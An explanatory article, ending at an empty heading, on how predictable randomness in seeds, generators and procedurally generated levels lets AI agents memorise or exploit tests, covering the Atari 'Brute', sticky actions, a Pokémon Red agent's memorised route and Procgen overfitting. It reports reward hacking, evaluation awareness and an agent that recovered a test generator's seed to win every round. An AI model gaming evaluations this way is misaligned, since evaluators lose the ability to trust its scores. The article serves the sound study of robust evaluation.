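# Predictable randomness in the training and evaluation of AI systems

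## What makes randomness predictable, and to whom?

In the training and evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, predictable randomness means choices that designers intend to be random but that the system under test can know, guess, memorise or learn. These choices determine which levels of a game an agent plays, which inputs check a program that a model has written, the order of a network's training data, and which cases an auditor inspects. Nearly all of them come from deterministic software that starts from a short number, so anyone who runs the same software from the same number gets the same choices.

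Predictable randomness does no harm in most scientific uses. A weather simulation, for example, cannot gain an advantage by predicting its own random numbers. But when training rewards a system for a high score, anything that helps the system predict the test can raise its score without improving the skill the test is meant to measure.

### Where random choices enter

Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the network does better on examples or, in reinforcement learning, collects more of a numerical reward. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) identifies many points in this process at which the software draws random numbers. The software randomly splits the data into training and test sets. It draws the starting weights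 at random, because a network whose weights all began equal would change them all in the same way and learn nothing. It groups the examples into random batches, and it crops, flips and recolours pictures at random. It also uses a technique called dropout, which temporarily switches off random parts of the network to keep it from fitting the training examples too closely.

In reinforcement learning, the environment in which the agent acts can also be random. A program may lay out a new maze for each attempt, move the opponents, or change the friction of a simulated floor. Both trainers and evaluators use procedural generation, in which a program produces levels, problems or scenarios from a starting number. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning with rules that admit exceptions, generates its questions this way. *DERELAB* tested eight models on 20 separate draws of the questions and found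 that the choice of draw had little effect on the results, with about 95% of the variance in accuracy common to the draws.

Tests of computer code often run a submitted program on random inputs and compare its answers with correct ones. If auditors can read only one record in a hundred, choosing records at random means that good behaviour has to extend to every record, provided that nobody can predict which ones will be chosen.

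### A small generator, worked through

These choices come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that turns a short starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. While it runs, the generator holds numbers in memory, called its state, that determine all its later outputs.

One of the simplest designs is the linear congruential generator. It multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant, divides by a third and keeps only the remainder. With small constants the arithmetic fits on the back of an envelope:

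x(t+1) = 5x(t) + 3 mod 16

Take 7 as the seed. Five times 7 plus 3 is 38, which leaves a remainder of 6 on division by 16. Five times 6 plus 3 is 33, which leaves 1. Carrying on gives

7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4

and then 7 again, after which the whole run repeats.

The sequence goes through all 16 possible values before it repeats. This follows from a theorem that Hull and Dobell published in 1962 and that *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) restates. A generator of this kind produces every value if and only if it meets three conditions. The added constant and the divisor, here 3 and 16, must share no factor greater than 1. The multiplier minus one, here 4, must be divisible by every prime factor of the divisor, here only 2. If the divisor is a multiple of 4, as 16 is, the multiplier minus one must also be a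 multiple of 4. A simple count of the outputs therefore reveals nothing wrong, because each value appears equally often and half of them are odd.

Yet odd and even numbers alternate without exception. Tao and colleagues explain that when the divisor is a power of two and the generator covers every value, the lowest binary digit of the output repeats every 2 steps, the next lowest every 4, the next every 8, and so on. In the toy sequence, the remainders on division by 4 repeat in the order 3, 2, 1, 0. Someone who noticed this pattern could cut the candidates for the next number from sixteen to four without knowing the formula.

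Someone who knows the formula needs only one output to predict the rest, because this generator's output is its state. Generators in serious use have a much larger state. The Mersenne Twister, which Python's standard random module uses, has a state of 624 32-bit numbers. A linear congruential generator still forms the core of PCG-64, the default generator in the numerical library NumPy.

### Why researchers fix the seed

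A program that behaves differently on every run is hard to debug. If training collapses at step 40,000 in one run out of ten, an engineer would first try to reproduce that run by restoring its seed. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for a widely used machine-learning library, lists experimentation, debugging and regression testing (checking that a code change has broken nothing) as the uses of deterministic runs. A constant seed produces the same series of random numbers each time in the same environment. It does not guarantee identical results across library versions or types of processor, where the arithmetic can differ slightly.

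Seeds also matter for fair comparison. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a model repeatedly with the same recipe, varying only the seed, which set some of the starting weights and the order of the data. The benchmark's 1,000 questions alone imply an error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The developers concluded that they had been reporting differences between recipes that were too small for their measurements to detect.

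Testing adds further variation to scores, because a language model normally picks each word partly by chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that the scores of nine models on three mathematics benchmarks had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across 20 seeds. On the smaller benchmarks, a single question changed the score by 2.5 to 3.3 points. Testers cannot always control this variation. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that most commercial providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, offered no seed setting in their public interfaces.

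Fixing one seed makes a result repeatable without making it representative. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) describes a short program that simulates a random walk, moving one step up or down at a time. With 439 as the seed, the first ten steps are all up, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. The walk is valid, but it would mislead anyone who saw only that one. Repeating the work under several seeds solves this problem, but researchers often don't do it. Of 85 language-processing papers surveyed in *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), 24 relied on a single fixed seed.

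A reader may wonder whether an author tried many seeds and kept the one that gave the best results. The TELOS Collaboration, a group of physicists, addresses this by computing each seed from the name of the data set with a hash function, which scrambles any text into a number of fixed length. *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (2025) recommends this for the group's own analyses, where it works well because no one picked the number. But anyone who knows the method and the name can also compute the seed, which is useful for open science but bad for a surprise test.

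### Unpredictable to whom?

Blum and Micali (1984) gave the subject its modern form in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*. They imagine a player who bets on a fair coin toss. If he bets before the toss, he wins half the time. If he bets while the coin is spinning, the laws of motion have already settled the outcome, but he can't solve the equations fast enough, even with a pocket calculator, so he still wins half the time. With a powerful computer that can photograph the coin and compute its speed and momentum, he might win 51% of the time.

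The coin stays the same while the observer's computing power changes, and Blum and Micali conclude that randomness is relative to a model of computation and a stated amount of resources. On this view, whether a list of test cases is random or predictable depends on the observer's knowledge and resources, both of which can grow even if the test does not change.

Their definition requires that no feasible method guess the next bit, a single 0 or 1, noticeably better than a coin toss would. The generator runs on a random seed of k bits, and a predictor receives the first i bits of the output and guesses bit i+1. The predictor may be any procedure whose size stays within some fixed power of k, the usual mathematical standard for "feasible". The generator passes this next-bit test if, for every such predictor and every polynomial Q, the guess is correct with probability below 1/2 + 1/Q(k) at every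 position i, once k is large enough.

A pseudorandom generator is cryptographic if it is believed that no feasible computation can predict its next output better than chance without the seed. Blum and Micali proved that any efficient predictor for their generator could be converted into an efficient method for solving the discrete logarithm problem, a problem in modular arithmetic long thought intractable for ordinary computers. The guarantee depends on that problem being intractable, which they did not prove.

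Andrew Yao showed soon afterwards that a generator passes the next-bit test if and only if it passes every feasible statistical test, meaning every efficient procedure meant to distinguish the generator's output from true coin tosses. One direction is plain, because guessing the next bit is itself such a procedure. The proof of the other direction starts with a string of true coin tosses and replaces them with generated bits one position at a time. If some procedure treats the original string and the fully generated one differently, its results must shift at some position along the way, and that shift can be used to predict the bit there.

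A sequence can pass a particular set of statistical tests and still be predictable, because such tests check only for chosen flaws, such as too many zeros. Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone (1996) point out in *Pseudorandom Bits and Sequences*, a chapter of a standard cryptography handbook, that linear congruential generators pass the usual tests, although an observer can reconstruct the rest of a sequence from part of it without knowing the constants. The digits of pi, which anyone can look up, also pass, as Holohan (2023) notes in *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy*.

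*A Simple Unpredictable Pseudo-Random Number Generator* (Blum, Blum and Shub, 1986) studies the digits of fractions such as 1/7 (0.142857…). For a suitable prime P, the digits of 1/P repeat only after P − 1 places and are very evenly distributed. If P has 100 digits, the sequence is longer than any computer could print. Yet 2n + 1 consecutive digits are enough to recover an n-digit P, so 201 digits let anyone compute the whole sequence, backwards as well as forwards.

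The formal definition describes what happens as seeds grow without limit, so Menezes and colleagues caution that it offers only indirect evidence about a particular generator with a seed of a particular length. It also assumes that the seed is random and secret.

### How hard is the seed to guess?

No generator can produce more sequences than it has seeds. A 32-bit seed allows at most 2^32 sequences, about 4.3 billion, regardless of their length or the quality of the generator. Leonid Levin observes in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* that a pseudorandom string is never strictly random, but that showing this takes an unrealistic amount of time, such as an exhaustive search for the seed. With a short seed, that search is practical. Trying every 32-bit seed takes about 72 minutes at a million seeds a second.

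Min-entropy is the usual measure of how hard a seed is to guess. *Discussion on the Full Entropy Assumption of the SP 800-90 Series* (Buller, Kaufer and colleagues, 2023), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives it as −log2(p) bits, where p is the probability of the most likely value. If a value has k bits of min-entropy, the best single guess succeeds with probability 2^−k.

| How the seed arises | Possible values | Min-entropy |
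|---|---|---|
| A constant written in public code | 1 | 0 bits |
| Uniform choice from 0 to 9,999 | 10,000 | about 13 bits |
| Clock time in microseconds, known to within 10 seconds | 10 million | about 23 bits |
| Uniform choice from 1 to 10^9 (TensorFlow's version of Keras) | 1 billion | about 30 bits |
| Uniform 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 32 bits |
| NumPy's default, 128 bits from the operating system | 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 bits |

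The clock and Keras entries come from Prabhu and colleagues' survey of how the main machine-learning libraries choose their seeds. The NumPy entry comes from Holohan.

Min-entropy is deliberately defined by the probability of the most likely value alone. Suppose a programmer uses 42 as the seed half the time and a perfectly random 128-bit number otherwise. Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure, averages over all the possible values and comes to 65 bits, which makes the seed look strong. The min-entropy is one bit, because an opponent who guesses 42 is right half the time.

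The example is plausible, since Holohan cites several counts in which people's supposedly random seeds cluster on 0, 1, 42 and 1234. The number 42 is a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, and AI coding assistants seem to have made it a nearly universal seed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 public submissions to contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, roughly two in five of the submissions that set a seed used 42 at least once. In May 2026 the share was 91.9%. When the same contestant made several submissions to the same competition, those with comments that sounded machine-written were also more likely to use 42. If an evaluator chose 42 with 91.9% probability, the min-entropy of the seed would be about an eighth of a bit. Contestants have no reason to hide their seeds, so the figure is evidence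 of what programmers type by default, not of what careful testers do.

Later processing cannot make up for a shortage of randomness. Menezes and colleagues describe a 56-bit key made by choosing a 16-bit secret and expanding it with a complicated but public function. The key looks like any other, but an opponent can find it by running each possible secret through the same function. This takes about 2^15 guesses on average, compared with 2^55 for a truly random key. Similarly, if even the strongest cryptographic generator creates a test from a seed between 0 and 9,999, there are only ten thousand possible tests, and an opponent can list them all.

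### Four routes to predictability

A random choice can fail because someone knows or can guess the seed. For example, Scientific American's *These math tricks can make rare Pokémon appear out of nowhere* explains that Pokémon Emerald always starts its generator from zero, and that the next generation of the games took the seed from the console's clock and the time a player spent before continuing a saved game. Players with good timing could bring about encounters that were meant to be rare. Published seeds, default seeds and seeds computed from a file name have the same weakness, and the remedy is a secret seed with enough min-entropy.

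Even when the seed is long and secret, an observer who sees enough of a generator's output can work out its internal state and predict the numbers that follow. For the toy generator, one number is enough. Holohan reports that the Mersenne Twister requires 624 consecutive outputs, and that an attack on PCG took 20,000 hours of processor time. A cryptographic generator prevents this but is slower, ranging from 50% slower to 200 times slower in the comparisons Holohan found. The default generators in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and NumPy are all non-cryptographic. An AI system being tested would seldom see the raw numbers, only the levels or questions built from them, which makes the state harder but not impossible to infer.

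A system can predict repeated cases without knowing anything about the generator. If an agent meets the same ten levels throughout training, it can memorize ten sequences of moves and never learn to play. A cryptographic generator doesn't prevent this. Even if the levels come from a secret 256-bit seed, once the agent has seen all ten, the next one carries at most 3.3 bits of min-entropy, or none if the order is fixed. Only cases the system has not met before can expose this memorization, so testers keep some back. A held-out case is a test case or configuration that the system never encounters during training or search and that testers use only for the final check.

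Finally, the cases may be new every time and still share a pattern. A generator regularity is a pattern in generated cases that comes from the generating program rather than the task. The alternation of odd and even numbers in the toy sequence is a small example. If a maze program always put the exit on the right-hand wall, an agent trained on its mazes could do well by heading right, whatever the seed and however strong the random number generator. Such patterns enter when a program turns random numbers into levels or problems, so the finished cases are the place to look for them.

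Any of these routes may lead a system to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Predictable conditions can also contribute to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, whether or not it says so.

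## Have learning agents exploited fixed sequences and deterministic game worlds?

Several have, and in one well-known case the experimenters had randomised the wrong thing. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it knew about an old task when it learns a new one. They evolved their networks using a program that scored a population of candidates, copied the best ones with small random changes, and repeated this over many generations. They later contributed the story to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts.

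During its lifetime, each network encountered a series of objects, each several times, and either ate them or left them alone. It was rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. Every generation, the experimenters randomly changed which objects were edible. Evolution therefore could not build this knowledge into the networks, so each network should have had to learn it from experience.

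The best networks had almost no connections or internal neurons, and they ignored most of their sensory input. Lehman and colleagues compare this to a blind person identifying poisonous mushrooms by colour. The networks succeeded because food and poison always alternated. A network only had to reverse its most recent reward to eat every other object, so it could choose correctly each time without identifying the object. The problem went away when the experimenters presented the items in random order.

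The account gives no scores, but the diagnosis is persuasive, because a network that ignores what it is shown cannot be telling food from poison. In terms of min-entropy, the edibility of a given object was hard to guess, while the edibility of the next object was certain once the series had begun. The networks had not memorised a long sequence, and there was no pseudorandom generator behind the order for them to predict. They had picked up a generator regularity, a rule that works for a series of any length and any set of objects, so drawing new edible objects in each generation could never have exposed it. (The same collection describes digital organisms that stopped replicating when they received the inputs of a test.)

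### Why an Atari game always went the same way

Much more evidence comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, software released in 2013 that lets AI agents play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. An agent receives the screen image, chooses joystick actions and tries to collect points. Researchers used it to test whether one learning method could do well on many games without special knowledge of any of them.

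The Atari 2600 had no built-in source of randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that programmers commonly used a linear feedback shift register, a simple pseudorandom generator that shifts a row of bits by one place and computes the new bit from some of the others. Its seed had to be stored in the game cartridge, so the generator always started in the same state. Programmers therefore made the game draw a number on every frame, even during the title screen, so that the generator's state when play began depended on the unpredictable moment at which the player started. Other games took their randomness from the player's actions. River Raid used its random numbers to vary the movements of enemies, and in Adventure a bat stole items and hid them around the game world.

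A computer-controlled agent can start on exactly the same frame every time, which removes the randomness that human players used to supply. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that every game began in the same state, and that in almost all of them the same sequence of actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore do well with an open-loop policy, a fixed list of actions carried out regardless of what is on the screen. The researchers hoped for closed-loop policies, which choose each action in response to the current situation, but a score alone did not show which kind of policy an agent was using.

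### The Brute

Some of the same researchers had built an algorithm, called the Brute, to exploit this weakness. It stores every game it has played in a tree, where each node represents all the actions taken and screens seen since the game began. In a deterministic game, trying an action once at a node is enough to learn exactly what it leads to and how many points it earns. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the stored games and gives each action the value of the best continuation found so far. It then replays the best stored game, occasionally taking a random action in search of a better one. If the change earns more points, the Brute includes it in later replays.

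The Brute does not generalise. It treats identical screens as unrelated if different actions led to them, so nothing it learns in one place helps in another.

Machado and colleagues compared it with two conventional learners. Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large share of the Atari games, uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen image. Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST makes similar estimates from hand-designed features of the image. Each method played for 50 million frames, about nine and a half days of normal play, and its score was its average over the last 100 games.

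The Brute had the highest score of the three methods on Asterix and Space Invaders and the lowest on the other three games. On Freeway it scored 1.1, while both learners scored about 32. It had done better in an earlier evaluation under a different protocol where, according to Machado and colleagues, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games, even though it cannot generalise.

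### Sticky actions

To separate memorisation from skill, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At every frame, the software sometimes ignores the agent's new choice and repeats whatever action it carried out on the frame before. If ς (a form of the Greek letter sigma) is the probability of repeating, the rule is:

- with probability 1 − ς, carry out the agent's new action;
- with probability ς, carry out the previous action again.

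They set ς to 0.25. A new action then takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time, and later still about 6% of the time. A frame lasts about a sixtieth of a second, so these delays are small for an agent that watches the screen and can correct itself.

These delays ruin a memorised list of actions. The chance that ten changes of action all take effect on time is 0.75^10, or about 5.6%. For 50 changes it is less than one in a million. Once a delay has altered the game, the remaining actions on the list no longer fit the situation. The Brute can in principle handle chance, because its tree can estimate how often an action leads to each outcome. But the delays create so many possible histories that the tree will rarely contain the current one.

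Average scores on the five games, from Machado and colleagues:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), deterministic | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
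| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix and fell from first place to last. DQN lost 11%, or 378 points, less than the standard deviation of 420 across its deterministic runs. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. That is fair as a comparison between the agents, although Sarsa(λ) lost nearly a fifth of its score on both Asterix and Space Invaders.

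The experiment showed that scores on the deterministic benchmark did not distinguish agents that memorised from agents that did not, so a high score was weak evidence of skill. The Brute's collapse does not prove that ordinary learners had also been memorising, because its designers built it to memorise. DQN's small drops in score suggest that it mostly had not memorised these five games.

The remedy came into wider use, which made new results harder to compare with older ones. *Dopamine*, a software framework for this kind of research (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), switched sticky actions on by default. The published results for DQN and three of its successors, C51, Rainbow and IQN, had all come from games without them. In Castro and colleagues' tests, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but Rainbow still beat DQN. The order of the newer agents changed on Seaquest, where C51 led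 by a wide margin under the published settings and IQN led under the new defaults. The defaults also changed when a training game ended and how often the agents tried random actions, so the reversal can't be attributed to sticky actions alone.

### Why random starting positions are not enough

A less intrusive remedy is to vary only the start of the game. Hausknecht and Stone tested this in 2015, along with two other disturbances, on two agents made with NEAT, a method for evolving neural networks. Memorizing-NEAT had evolved on fully deterministic games, and randomized-NEAT had evolved on the same games with a random action 0.5% of the time. Randomized-NEAT scored lower without disturbances but tolerated them better. They reasoned that a good disturbance should lower memorizing-NEAT's score without affecting randomized-NEAT's.

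They ran both agents on all 61 games that the environment then supported. Random actions drastically reduced memorizing-NEAT's performance, even at a rate of 0.5%, or one frame in 200. Randomly repeating the last action hurt memorizing-NEAT just as much but had very little effect on randomized-NEAT. Machado and colleagues treat these random repeats as equivalent to sticky actions.

The random start delayed play by 0 to 499 frames. It changed memorizing-NEAT's score in every game except Pitfall, where the agent scored zero either way. But it also hurt randomized-NEAT considerably, and Hausknecht and Stone thought it might be too harsh. Each comparison was a single evaluation of the 61 games, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact size of any effect.

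Machado and colleagues do not recommend random starts as a defence, because methods like the Brute still perform well under them. This is compatible with the results above, although those seem to favour random starts as a rough defence. Memorizing-NEAT had finished evolving before the test and had prepared for only one opening, whereas an agent that keeps learning while the starts vary can record a separate sequence for each. A delay of 0 to 499 frames allows at most 500 starts, or about 9 bits of min-entropy, and once play begins the game is as deterministic as before. The Brute's histories include the screens, so different openings can lead to different branches of its tree. In Freeway, an initial delay has no effect.

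Some researchers had instead started agents from positions sampled from a human's play. This tests agents in more varied situations, but Machado and colleagues point to the same weakness, since the game is still deterministic from each position. It also makes scores harder to compare. In Pong, for example, an agent that starts late in the game can't earn all 21 points available in a full game. Adding more starting positions makes memorisation harder but doesn't rule it out. The same issue arises when agents train on a fixed set of generated levels.

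One argument for leaving the games deterministic is that a perfect sequence of actions is a genuine solution to a game that never varies. Random starts at least leave the agent in full control of its actions. Hausknecht and Stone acknowledge that any randomness imposed from outside the game will lower a learner's performance, and they suggest that two-player games, where the opponent supplies the uncertainty, might be better in the long run. They also ask whether an agent that memorises many deterministic games can be called general. Machado and colleagues answer that in most problems of interest outside the benchmark, nobody can reproduce a sequence of situations exactly. Memorisation therefore makes the Atari score misleading if it is supposed to predict performance on those problems.

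Some sources of randomness are more suitable than others. Replacing an action with a random one can be fatal in a game such as Q*bert, where a single wrong move sends the player off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent can stop pressing before it reaches the edge and will probably be safe. Unpredictable communication delays between agent and game would also discourage memorisation, but they would make results differ between computers. Machado and colleagues count reproducibility among the advantages of sticky actions. However, if an evaluator reset the generator behind the sticky actions to the same seed before every game, the delays they cause would repeat and the game would be deterministic again.

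### The Pokémon Red agent

In October 2023 the programmer Peter Whidden published a video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning*, about an agent that learned to play Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game. One chapter is titled "RNG manipulation", where RNG stands for random number generator. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* reports Whidden's finding that the agent always took the same strange route from the starting town to its first wild Pokémon. That exact series of button presses guaranteed that its first ball would catch the Pokémon.

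In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis and colleagues, including Whidden, explain why this is possible. Wild encounters, critical hits and the strength of a Pokémon all look random, but the player's input influences the random numbers behind them. If the player repeats exactly the same actions, the game responds in the same way. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, commonly exploit this.

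The training setup would have favoured such a route. GamesRadar reports that Whidden rewarded the agent for the total level of its Pokémon, so a quick catch raised the reward immediately, and that he ran 40 sessions at a time, each covering two hours of game time. According to *The Environment*, a page from a later project on the same game, that project started every run after an early errand in the story, partly to match Whidden's video. An agent that begins from the same saved point thousands of times has many chances to find a lucky sequence and repeat it.

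The reported facts are consistent with the agent having memorised a trajectory, as the Brute does. In that case, a run happened to end in a first-throw catch, training made the button presses that led to it more likely, and the same presses worked again from the same starting point. This would require no knowledge of how the game produces its random numbers. GamesRadar credits the agent with having "spontaneously learned the very art of RNG manipulation", while Pleines and colleagues, citing the video, write only that trained agents "could potentially" take advantage of the game's determinism.

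Exploiting a fixed sequence requires an agent to act consistently. Pleines and colleagues' agents choose their actions partly by chance, so runs with identical starts soon diverge. An agent that picks the right button 99% of the time would complete a route of 30 presses only about 74% of the time. If Whidden's agent took the same route every time, training must have made it almost certain to choose each step. Software can time its button presses more easily than human players of Pokémon Emerald, where, according to Scientific American, the random value changes about 60 times a second.

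Delaying the start by a few frames would help settle the question. A memorised route should then stop working reliably, whereas an agent that could predict the generator would find a different route to suit the new numbers. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more recent agent could make such predictions. In a constructed test, it recovered the seed of the test's generator and then made the best choice in every round, which does not require having seen the sequence before.

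### Language-model agents in fixed worlds

The recent evidence on agents built on language models is mostly about the conditions that allow memorisation rather than memorisation itself. Those conditions are still common. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites. A fixed seed determines all the content of each task, such as user profiles, product listings and messages, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. The developers chose this design so that every agent would face identical conditions. They also plan to publish the seeds and a correct sequence of actions for every task.

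This is the same determinism that the Brute exploited, but the agents have had far less exposure to it. The benchmark allows an agent 50 turns per task, while the Brute had 50 million frames per game. A language model that attempts a task once cannot discover a winning sequence by repetition. It could replay one only if it had trained on the published tasks or kept notes from earlier attempts. The risk therefore grows after publication and is greatest for developers who train on the same environments they later use for testing.

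Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee reproducible results. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model writes programs that imitate an environment it has observed. The researchers reset the environment and the random number generators to a set seed before every test episode, so that all methods started from the same situation. The language model's replies still varied. When the researchers sent the same request 50 times with the same seed, the first three replies each contained a different program, and 18 of the 50 matched the true environment exactly.

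Repeated conditions also make behaviour harder to interpret. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) studied language models playing card games with hidden information. Without memory of earlier hands, a model received the same prompt repeatedly. If it always chose the same action, it was impossible to tell from the action alone whether this was a considered strategy or a reflex. The researchers then gave the models memory and measured how often they still chose the same action whenever the same moves were legal. This share fell in 9 of the 13 testable combinations of model and game and rose slightly in one. The researchers judged the result across all 15 combinations indeterminate and did not establish what caused the changes.

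Varying the seed is a more direct check for memorisation. *EMemBench* (2026) tests how well agents remember their own experiences in text adventures and in Crafter, a survival game in which the seed determines the map and where creatures appear. Accuracy changed little from seed to seed, with standard deviations ranging from 1.2 percentage points for the open model Qwen3-VL-32B to about 4.5 for GPT-5.1 in Crafter. A model that had memorised one of these worlds should have scored noticeably higher there, so the narrow spread is mild evidence against that kind of memorisation. However, the spread would be just as narrow if a model had seen all of the worlds before.

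## Does generating new levels or problems by program prevent memorisation?

Generating levels by program can stop an agent from memorising individual levels if the program supplies enough different ones, but the agent can still learn patterns that the program builds into all of them.

Sticky actions disturb an agent's timing but leave the game unchanged. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) call such measures superficial because the agent keeps encountering nearly identical situations. They prefer procedural generation, which can give the agent a different level each time it plays.

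### From seed to level

A level generator builds a level in steps, using random numbers to make each choice. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, describe generators for four simple video games. The generator for Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, puts the player on the lowest empty row and the goal on the highest, turns each row between them into road, river or forest, then adds cars to the roads and floating logs to the rivers. A given seed always produces the same level. Justesen and colleagues estimate that their generators can produce about 10^8 different levels per game at low difficulty and 10^24 at high difficulty.

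Programs generate reasoning problems for language models in much the same way. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among a template, a problem generator and a verifier. For a sorting task, the generator draws a random list of numbers, the template turns the list into a question, and the verifier compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program. A generator can also start from the answer. For an integration problem, it draws a function and differentiates it, and the model has to integrate the result, so the verifier doesn't have to integrate anything.

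Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, regard memorisation as inevitable when a simulator's seed never changes and the agent has enough experience. They therefore train on one set of seeds, test on another, and measure the generalisation gap:

gap = average score on the training seeds − average score on the test seeds

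A large gap means that the agent has overfitted, or learned things that hold only for its training cases. The agent can meet at most as many different starting conditions as there are training seeds, and fewer if several seeds produce the same level.

### How many levels are enough?

Whether generated levels prevent memorisation depends on the task. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained agents on between 1 and 100 seeds and always tested them on 100 others. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, about ten training seeds were enough for good generalisation. In Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position depends on the seed, five were enough. When the researchers made Thrower harder by placing five boxes at random and telling the agent which one to aim for, agents still overfitted with 100 training seeds.

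Overfitting also depended on the form of the input. Agents that balanced a pole on a cart did not overfit when they received four numbers describing the position and motion of the cart and pole, but did when they received an image instead. In another task, agents uncovered a picture of a handwritten digit piece by piece and had to name it. A gap between training and test performance remained even after training on 10,000 pictures, which suggests that the numbers above are small largely because those simulators contain little variation.

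Zhang, Ballas and Pineau tested for memorisation directly by corrupting the reward. They divided the possible situations into three regions and, with a set probability, multiplied the reward in each by a random number between −1 and 1. The multipliers stayed the same for a given seed but differed between seeds. Agents trained on one seed learned the meaningless multipliers. Agents trained on 100 seeds could not learn them all and followed the true reward, except when every region was corrupted.

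Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI asked the same question about richer games. Their Procgen Benchmark contains 16 games in which a program sets the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. Once a level has been generated, the game is deterministic. In Chaser, even the enemies' apparently random decisions depend on the level's seed. The agent sees a small colour image and chooses among 15 actions.

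Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on levels drawn from the full range. With small training sets, agents overfitted strongly in almost every game. Closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the training set passed a certain size, even though agents had less time to memorise each level. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the easier levels in a large set, which help an agent learn skills that it can use on harder ones.

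Larger networks did better on unseen levels, even though they have more room to memorise. The standard Procgen test of generalisation uses a single set size, 500 training levels, because training on many set sizes takes a lot of computation. At that size, most games still show a considerable gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels. In some games the gap is small only because the agents did badly on both.

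In a further experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Each attempt began on the first level, the agent moved to the next when it succeeded, and the attempt ended when it failed. This resembles training on an Atari game and would suit a list of memorised moves like the Brute's. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels. Tests on randomly chosen levels then showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

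Agents rarely got past the 20th level during this training, so they in effect trained on only about twenty levels. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the harm came from the fixed order and how much from having few levels. It does show that a rising training score can be misleading, since anyone who watched only that score would have seen steady progress.

### Overfitting to the generator

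Justesen and colleagues tested training on an unlimited supply of generated levels. They first trained agents on a single human-designed level of Zelda, a dungeon game. The agents averaged 6.97 of a possible 8 points on that level, but between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four human-designed levels. Pressing buttons at random scored higher on three of those four.

The researchers then generated a new level for every attempt. For some agents, they made the levels slightly harder after each win and slightly easier after each loss. In Frogs, these agents won 57% of the hardest generated test levels, which they had not trained on, but none of the five levels that people had designed.

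More seeds could hardly have fixed this, because the agents already played a new level every time. They had learned to play the levels that one program made. Justesen and colleagues compared 1,000 generated Frogs levels with the five human-designed ones. One human-designed level had a river on the starting row, which their generator never produced. The other four were closer to some of the generated levels, and the researchers could not say exactly why the agents failed on these four.

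The outcome varied between games. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems and avoids bullets, an agent trained on hard generated levels did about as well on human-designed ones, although this result came from a single training run. Another Solarfox agent, which had never progressed beyond easy levels, jittered around its starting point. Justesen and colleagues think this was because the generator regularly placed gems there in easy levels.

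### Logic problems that give away their answers

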